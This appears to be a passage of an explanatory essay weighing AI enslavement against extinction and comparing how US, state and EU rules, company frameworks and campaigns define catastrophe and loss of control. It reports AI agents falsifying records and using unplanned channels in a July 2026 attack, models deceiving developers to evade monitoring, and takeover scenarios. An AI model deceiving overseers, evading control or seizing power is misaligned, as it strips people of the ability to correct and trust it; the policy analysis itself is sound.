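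Each of these points could fail under AI rule. Rulers with total surveillance could make suicide impossible, as do the tyrants who torment most of the population in Parfit's imaginary case Hell Three. People's lives might not be worth living. And AI rule could become permanent through mechanisms the Soviet government lacked, such as guardian systems that never grow old or change sides.

For someone who adds up well-being across all generations, the comparison depends mainly on how bad the enslaved lives are and whether people escape. Let a year of free life be worth 1 and extinction 0. Assume that escape, if it comes, comes early in a very long future, and that the population is the same either way. Enslavement is then better than extinction if

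chance of escape × 1 + chance of no escape × value of an enslaved year > 0

| Value of a year of enslaved life | Chance of escape needed to make enslavement better than extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (poor but worth living) | None |
| −0.1 (slightly worse than no life) | 9% |
| −1 (as bad as free life is good) | 50% |
| −10 (extreme suffering) | 91% |

With the constant 1% yearly chance of escape considered earlier, people would be enslaved for about a century on average, and in this calculation millions of good years afterwards would outweigh even extreme suffering. If escape were impossible, the same suffering would make extinction far better. Anyone who claims that enslavement is worse than death therefore needs to say how long it would last. Some people would deny that the happiness of later generations can make up for the torment of earlier ones, and they might prefer extinction even if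 the chance of escape were good.

After the last person dies, nothing gets worse, but in a miserable future suffering can increase with every additional victim and year. Parfit held that more uncompensated suffering is always bad, without any upper limit. Writers concerned with risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks) therefore regard some futures with survivors as much worse than extinction. An AI that could run copies of human minds might create far more victims than the number of people Earth could feed. Greenblatt thought such treatment unlikely, but that doesn't make it less severe.

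Survival can also be a bad outcome. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that if only one person or a small group survived the arrival of advanced AI, the result would be unimaginable suffering, probably followed by extinction anyway.

Person-affecting views have particular trouble with enslavement, as McMahan shows using an argument of Parfit's. World domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations everyone alive would be someone who would never have existed had humanity stayed free. If a slave born in 2300 has a life worth living, domination wasn't worse for them. Roberts's version of the person-affecting view can still count the slave's loss, because the slave exists and the rulers could have treated that same person better.

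But counting the misery of future people while ignoring the happiness they would miss has an awkward result. Suppose 99% of the slaves had decent lives and 1% had lives of agony. The agony would count in favour of extinction, and the decent lives would be given no weight. Since even a free society will contain some lives of agony, the same reasoning seems to favour painless extinction over ordinary survival. Anyone who wants to avoid this must let happy lives offset miserable ones in some way, which concedes part of Parfit's position.

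### Whether good AI successors would make up for the loss

Both of Parfit's reasons for thinking extinction so bad concern what would be lost. If conscious AI systems survived, led happy lives and continued science and the arts, much less would be lost. Someone who cares only about total happiness, whoever feels it, could even consider it an improvement if happier machines replaced humanity. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers any intelligent life from Earth, so human extinction would not necessarily count as an existential catastrophe if such machines survived.

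Killing eight billion people would still be a catastrophe for them, whatever came later, and there are reasons to doubt that what followed would be good. Optimists argue that more intelligent beings are better able to improve the world, but they might not use that ability. An AI that exterminated people for a tiny amount of extra resources would have shown little sign of caring about anyone's well-being. It might also feel nothing. If the chance that humanity's AI successors are conscious is 50%, the expected happiness is halved, and no human would be left to find out if they weren't.

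A peaceful replacement avoids some of these objections. People might live in great comfort, choose to have fewer children each generation, and die out over several centuries while AI systems carry on. This is close to Glover's pill, and on Roberts's view it need not be worse than survival. On the utilitarian view, whether it is worse depends on how good the AI systems' lives are. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes another view, that people should conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. Someone with this view would regret humanity's end even if the successors were just as good, much as a curator would regret losing an old painting even if a better one could replace it. It is hard to say how much happiness this attachment should outweigh, and the wish to conserve one's own species may be partly favouritism.

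People could also survive in comfort without any influence over the future, which some attendees at the 2026 summit didn't consider a catastrophe. They may be right if only well-being matters, but those who value self-government for its own sake will disagree. Even a utilitarian should accept the practical objection that the good treatment could end and people would have no power to prevent it. AI rulers who had cared for people for ten thousand years could still change their policy the following year.

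## How laws, company policies and campaigns use the distinction

A legislature that regulates AI has to decide which disasters its law covers, even if it doesn't settle how much the loss of future generations matters. Some laws name human extinction. Others set thresholds for deaths and financial damage that are so low that a single airliner crash could exceed them. The choice affects what companies must look for, what they must report and which systems a government may forbid.

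### Extinction in American federal law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the US Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the gravest risks to the country and the world. It defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction", and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. Neither definition specifies a number of deaths or a sum of money. Both are now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code.

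Congress therefore chose the narrow meaning of "existential" that Vold and Harris found only one author defending. If AI systems enslaved five billion people forever, Ord and Bostrom would call it an existential catastrophe, but under the Act it would be a global catastrophe at most. The Act would classify an irreversible collapse the same way. An earlier version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), included events that destroy civilisation in its definition of global catastrophic risk. The enacted text doesn't mention destruction, though anything that destroyed civilisation would presumably also harm it significantly.

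The Act also has a combined term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which is wider than either of its parts. It covers threats that may cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, so a cyberattack that disabled the American power grid could qualify even if the rest of the world were unaffected. The Act's examples include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and emerging technologies, whether the harm is intentional or accidental.

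These definitions have few practical consequences, because the Act places duties on officials but not on AI developers. The officials had to report to Congress within a year and must report again every ten years. Willis and colleagues wrote their 2024 assessment for this purpose. Ten years may be an adequate interval for supervolcanoes, but it is far too long for AI, given how much it has changed since 2024.

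### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to the developers themselves. The text enacted in September 2025, which is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two results:

- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property.

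The harm must come from a single incident in which the model did one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

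The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a dangerous system could escape before its release.

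New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is now almost identical to California's, with the same thresholds and the same three kinds of conduct in its amended text. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states first considered a higher threshold. An earlier draft of California's bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed, required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives New York's original threshold as 100 or more.

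A model that could kill 60 people and a model that could kill everyone both pose a catastrophic risk under these laws. Extinction is therefore covered, although neither definition mentions it. But several of the disasters in this literature are not clearly covered:

- Gradual disempowerment involves no single incident, and people might lose all their influence without anyone dying or any property being damaged.
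- Kasirzadeh's accumulation of smaller shocks could ruin a society even if each shock stayed below the threshold.
- A war in which AI software mistook a flock of birds for missiles would probably fall outside, because the software would have made an error without evading control or committing anything like a crime.
- Both laws exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so they do little about the US military's own use of AI in war.

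The exclusions make sense for state laws about commercial developers. They also leave AI-driven conflict between countries mostly to other rules. Maas and colleagues consider such conflict one of the more likely routes to a global catastrophe.

The two laws have a second, lower threshold for reporting. A "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that injures one person. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but both states require them to warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

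The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is hard to classify under this definition. Nobody died, so the attack could qualify only as deception. Some of the agents falsified records, and the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not deception. Cotra and her critics would probably disagree about whether the attack showed a materially increased risk of 50 deaths, which is a matter of judgement.

### When control counts as lost

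European rules put more weight on control itself. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists loss of control as one of a few systemic risks that developers must assess. The code defines this as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments, uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues compared the code with the report's 2025 edition and noted that loss of control under the code can be reversible. The 2026 edition still focuses on cases in which people have no clear path to regaining control.

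A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control much more loosely, in a passage that Stix and colleagues quote in full. The definition covers behaviour such as acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope and subverting a shutdown mechanism. Read literally, it would include a chatbot that wrote 300 words when its user had asked for 200.

Suppose an AI agent ignores an instruction on Monday, escapes from its test environment on Tuesday, and runs on rented computers until an engineer deletes it on Thursday. Control is lost on Monday under the Senate bill, but under the European code it is lost on Tuesday and regained on Thursday. Under the report's definition it is probably never lost, because engineers know how to find and delete the agent.

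A broad definition is useful for collecting early warnings, but officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may stop reading them, a danger Stix and colleagues compare to crying wolf. The report's definition picks out the cases that matter most, but it is a poor trigger for an emergency response, because by the time officials could be sure that nobody had a path back to control, it would be too late to respond.

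### The companies' own thresholds

The leading AI companies set their own thresholds before most of these laws existed, and their numerical thresholds were higher than those in the laws. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Both dollar figures are hundreds of times California's threshold.

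In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind instead identifies levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm unless further safeguards are in place. Stix and colleagues note that the company has committed to assess some abilities that could help a system "undermine human control". The 2025 framework did not attach a death toll to these abilities.

A company that used only the higher figures could decide that a model able to help kill 500 people was below its threshold, but California law would still require it to assess that risk. The law lets companies set several tiers of threshold, so a developer could keep its own standard for the worst outcomes and add a lower one to comply.

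None of these company thresholds requires extinction. A threshold of thousands of deaths is also far below the 830 million that the forecasters' definition of a global catastrophe would now require. A company that calls a risk "catastrophic" is usually discussing an event about as deadly as a severe earthquake, even if its founders have spoken publicly about the end of humanity.

### A ban on the ability to destroy or disempower humanity

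The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act directly names the worst outcomes. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill on 23 September 2026, and it has not become law. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would ban any system that meets either of two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that outperform people at most kinds of mental work, and the second covers systems capable of both planning and achieving humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

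The bill's test is capability, so even a perfectly obedient system would be illegal if it could disempower humanity. RAND's team took a similar approach to extinction, asking whether an AI could cause it and leaving aside whether it would try. The Californian law instead has a company assess whether its model creates a foreseeable risk of harm, which depends partly on its safeguards.

"Disempowerment" makes the definition much wider. According to RAND, an AI could exterminate people only if it could keep operating without them, which Lee thinks is probably decades away. An AI could seize power while it still needed human workers, so it might meet the definition many years earlier. An early summary from Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, mentioned only disempowerment, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". That example is wider still,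 because a coup in one country, however serious, would leave more than 95% of humanity under other governments and could be reversed.

Regulators can't safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity by letting it try, so they would have to look for warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. This is a good objection, at least for deception. If every leading model can deceive people in some circumstances, that trait doesn't help regulators tell which models are close to being able to take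 over. Supporters could reply that systems with these abilities are already too dangerous, but then the sponsors would need to defend the bill as a ban on present AI.

The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that penalties would include up to 20 years in prison and that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress. Some critics think the United States shouldn't pause without an international agreement, which is the same reasoning as in the arms race over autonomous weapons. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would take effect without one.

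The sponsors' arguments cover a much wider range of disasters than the second definition. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites the July attack, in which nobody died, and the possibility of AI-designed bioweapons that kill tens of millions. Speaking to reporters, Sanders compared a possible AI disaster to Chernobyl or a global pandemic. These are reasons to regulate AI strictly, but they don't by themselves explain why the line should be at systems that could destroy or disempower everyone.

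### Campaign statements

Campaigners don't need a definition that a court could apply, so they can name outcomes that statutes leave out. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement does not mention disempowerment or propose a specific policy.

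The preamble to the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which the Future of Life Institute organised, lists human economic obsolescence, disempowerment and losses of freedom and control, as well as extinction. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the condition that the ban should stay until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable.

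The longer list makes it easier for people who disagree about the danger to agree on the policy. Someone who considers extinction nearly impossible but fears rule by a few people using AI could sign the second statement and refuse the first. A signature on the second is therefore weaker evidence that the signer expects extinction. The 2023 statement is a clearer guide to what experts believe, though it doesn't indicate how likely its signatories thought extinction was.

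The table compares the thresholds.

| Text | Deaths | Money | Named outcome or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act of 2022 | No number | No number | Extinction; separately, significant harm to civilisation at the global scale |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Help with weapons, unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, or evading control |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
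| EU code of practice | No number | No number | Humans can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| International AI Safety Report | No number | No number | AI outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | No number | No number | Ability to destroy or disempower humanity, or superhuman cognition |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm |
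| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Large-scale devastation |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No number | No number | Capabilities that could lead to severe harm, including undermining human control |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Everyone | None | Extinction |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | No number | None | A range from economic obsolescence and disempowerment to extinction |

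### How the category sets the priority

Suppose AI carries a 60% chance of an event that kills 50 people, a 5% chance of one that kills 10% of humanity, and a 1% chance of extinction. The 60% and 5% figures are close to the LEAP experts' median forecasts for 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. Suppose also that a government can afford only one of three policies. The first would prevent the event that kills 50 people, the second would reduce the chance of losing 10% of humanity by a tenth, and the third would reduce the chance of extinction by a hundredth.

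| Event | Chance | Expected deaths | Effect of the policy | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people die | 60% | 30 | Removes the risk | 30 |
| 10% of humanity dies | 5% | 41.5 million | Cuts the risk by a tenth | 4.15 million |
| Extinction | 1% | 83 million | Cuts the risk by a hundredth | 830,000 |

Extinction causes the most expected deaths, but the policy against the global catastrophe prevents five times as many expected deaths as the policy against extinction. A government that wanted to save the most people now alive would therefore make the wrong choice if it ranked the dangers by their size.

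The order reverses again if future generations count. The third policy does as well as the second when extinction counts as the loss of 41.5 billion people, about 33 billion more than are alive today. At 10 billion births a century, roughly the rate behind Sagan and Turco's estimate, 33 billion people will be born in about 330 years. Someone who values future people as much as living ones should therefore prefer the third policy if humanity would otherwise last longer than that.

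That calculation assumes that the world's population recovers from the lesser catastrophe. If it stays a tenth smaller forever, as in the model Alexandrie and Eden describe, the lesser catastrophe also removes a tenth of all future people. The second policy then saves

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

of all present and future people, while the third saves

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The second policy remains five times as good, however long humanity lasts.

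*Democratising Risk* raises this worry more generally, arguing that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral and empirical assumptions, which can distort researchers' priorities among risks and the policies they recommend. It proposes more deliberative democracy and a separation between studying catastrophes and judging the ethics of extinction. In the worked example, the word "existential" conceals an assumption about birth rates after a disaster, which voters could reasonably want to know about before accepting that preventing extinction should come first.

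People may rank the policies differently because of their estimates of the risk as well as their ethics. If the chance of extinction were 10% instead of 1%, the third policy would prevent 8.3 million expected deaths and would be the best choice even for someone who cared only about the living. At 5%, it would tie with the best alternative. Many attendees at the 2026 summit gave much higher figures for extinction or disempowerment, and most superforecasters gave much lower ones for extinction, so the two groups could disagree about priorities even if they agreed about how much future people matter. The third policy would also win at a 1% chance if it could cut the risk by more than a twentieth. But nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a policy has reduced the risk of extinction by a hundredth, a twentieth or not at all.

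### The case for thresholds that officials can enforce

California and New York set their thresholds near the level of the small event, even though preventing it seems to do little to reduce expected deaths. They do so mainly because officials can count 50 deaths, investigate the incident, establish what a model did and fine a company that failed to report it, whereas nobody would be left to investigate an extinction. Companies still have to consider the worst cases, because every larger disaster also exceeds the threshold.

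This advantage is smaller than it seems. Before an incident, a company must judge whether the risk of 50 deaths is "foreseeable and material", and for a new kind of model that judgement may be almost as speculative as a forecast of extinction. Events on this scale should also be rare. If the chance of one over 24 years is 60%, officials will have very little experience to learn from. Incident reports will probably provide much more of the useful evidence, because their threshold is lower and one injury or a serious deception can be enough to meet it.

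A measurable threshold also does little if crossing it has few consequences. These laws mainly require companies to publish, report and follow their own frameworks. In New York the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest to which the main duties apply, the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% would reasonably want stronger powers, and voluntary promises are no substitute for them. Sanders's office says that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, but that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up.

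Vermeer thinks the choice between preventing extinction and preventing smaller disasters matters less than the debate suggests, because many of the same safeguards reduce both risks. Fewer nuclear warheads, limits on the most potent heat-trapping gases and better surveillance for new diseases would make it harder for an AI to kill everyone, and would be worth having even if no AI ever tried. Much of what the Californian law requires also reduces both risks. For example, stopping thieves from copying a dangerous model helps whether they could use it to kill 60 people or billions.

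Safeguards against the different outcomes overlap considerably but not completely. Disease surveillance would not stop AI from gradually replacing human decisions, and a law against dangerous models would not stop a president from using an obedient one to seize power. Some safeguards against one outcome could make another more likely. For example, placing all advanced AI under a single government agency might prevent a careless company from releasing a misaligned system, but it would also give whoever controlled the agency a powerful tool for a takeover. The people at the 2026 summit who wanted more work on human power grabs therefore had reason to be wary of policies designed only around extinction.

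### Planning for loss of control that people can reverse

Stix and colleagues make the most developed case for planning around a disaster that people can still contain. An emergency plan can't help after a permanent loss of control, so that outcome can only be prevented. When a disaster is containable, prepared officials have time to isolate systems, restore services and limit the damage.

They think society is likely to reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources and authority to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. The cause could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving the alignment problem would not remove the danger. If the chance of a serious malfunction were 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. Halving the yearly chance would reduce this to about 39%, which is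 a large improvement, but society would still need emergency plans.

Researchers can't yet say which capabilities or tendencies in a model lead to loss of control. Stix and colleagues therefore focus on three things its deployers can decide: the setting it works in, the resources it can reach and the actions it may take. An electricity company that wanted AI to plan repairs, for example, could decide all three.

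1. It classifies the power grid as a high-stakes setting and works out which hospitals, water pumps and other systems would fail if the AI made a serious mistake.
2. It asks whether the AI needs an internet connection to plan repairs. If not, it removes the connection.
3. It lets the AI read sensors and propose that a line be switched off, but requires an engineer to approve the switch.
4. It trains engineers to refuse if the AI tries to persuade them to give it more access.

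These steps don't depend on anyone's p(doom). A company could take them now, and they would limit the damage from a software fault, a hacker or a misaligned system. The agents in the July attack communicated through an unplanned channel, which is the kind of resource the second step should catch.

The plan also becomes less reliable as the danger grows. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems wider access and more authority. An electricity company whose rivals let AI switch lines instantly may stop waiting for its engineers' approval, and an army in a fast-moving war would have an even stronger reason to do the same. A capable misaligned system might also avoid causing any containable incident, and an emergency plan made for blackouts would then be of little use. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people welcome a peace treaty and get no clear warning before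 the AI systems attack.

Still, the same restrictions could make such a takeover harder to prepare, because a system with fewer connections and permissions has fewer ways to gain control of weapons or factories. Even someone who worries mostly about extinction therefore has a good reason to start by addressing recoverable loss of control, but this doesn't justify stopping there, particularly since Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment outside their scope.

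### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

According to a criticism reported in Scientific American, speculative disasters distract from present harms. This could mean that people who hear about extinction worry less about those harms, or that governments and funders spend less time and money on them.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how news headlines about AI affect people's worries. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, using headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but not less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more than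 existential risks did.

This is fairly strong evidence against the first version of the charge. The experiments were large, and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select a convenient result afterwards. But reading a few headlines is much less exposure than years of news coverage, and the participants didn't have to choose which risks to worry about, whereas a legislative committee that spends a month on superintelligence can't spend that month on automated hiring. To test the second version, researchers would need to compare bills, hearings and research budgets before and after extinction became a prominent topic, and estimate what would have happened if it hadn't.

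The July 2026 attack suggests that a smaller incident can also draw attention to larger risks. Sanders and Casar used the attack, which killed nobody, to argue for a bill about the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. They might have had more trouble getting attention if their only evidence had been a hypothetical scenario.
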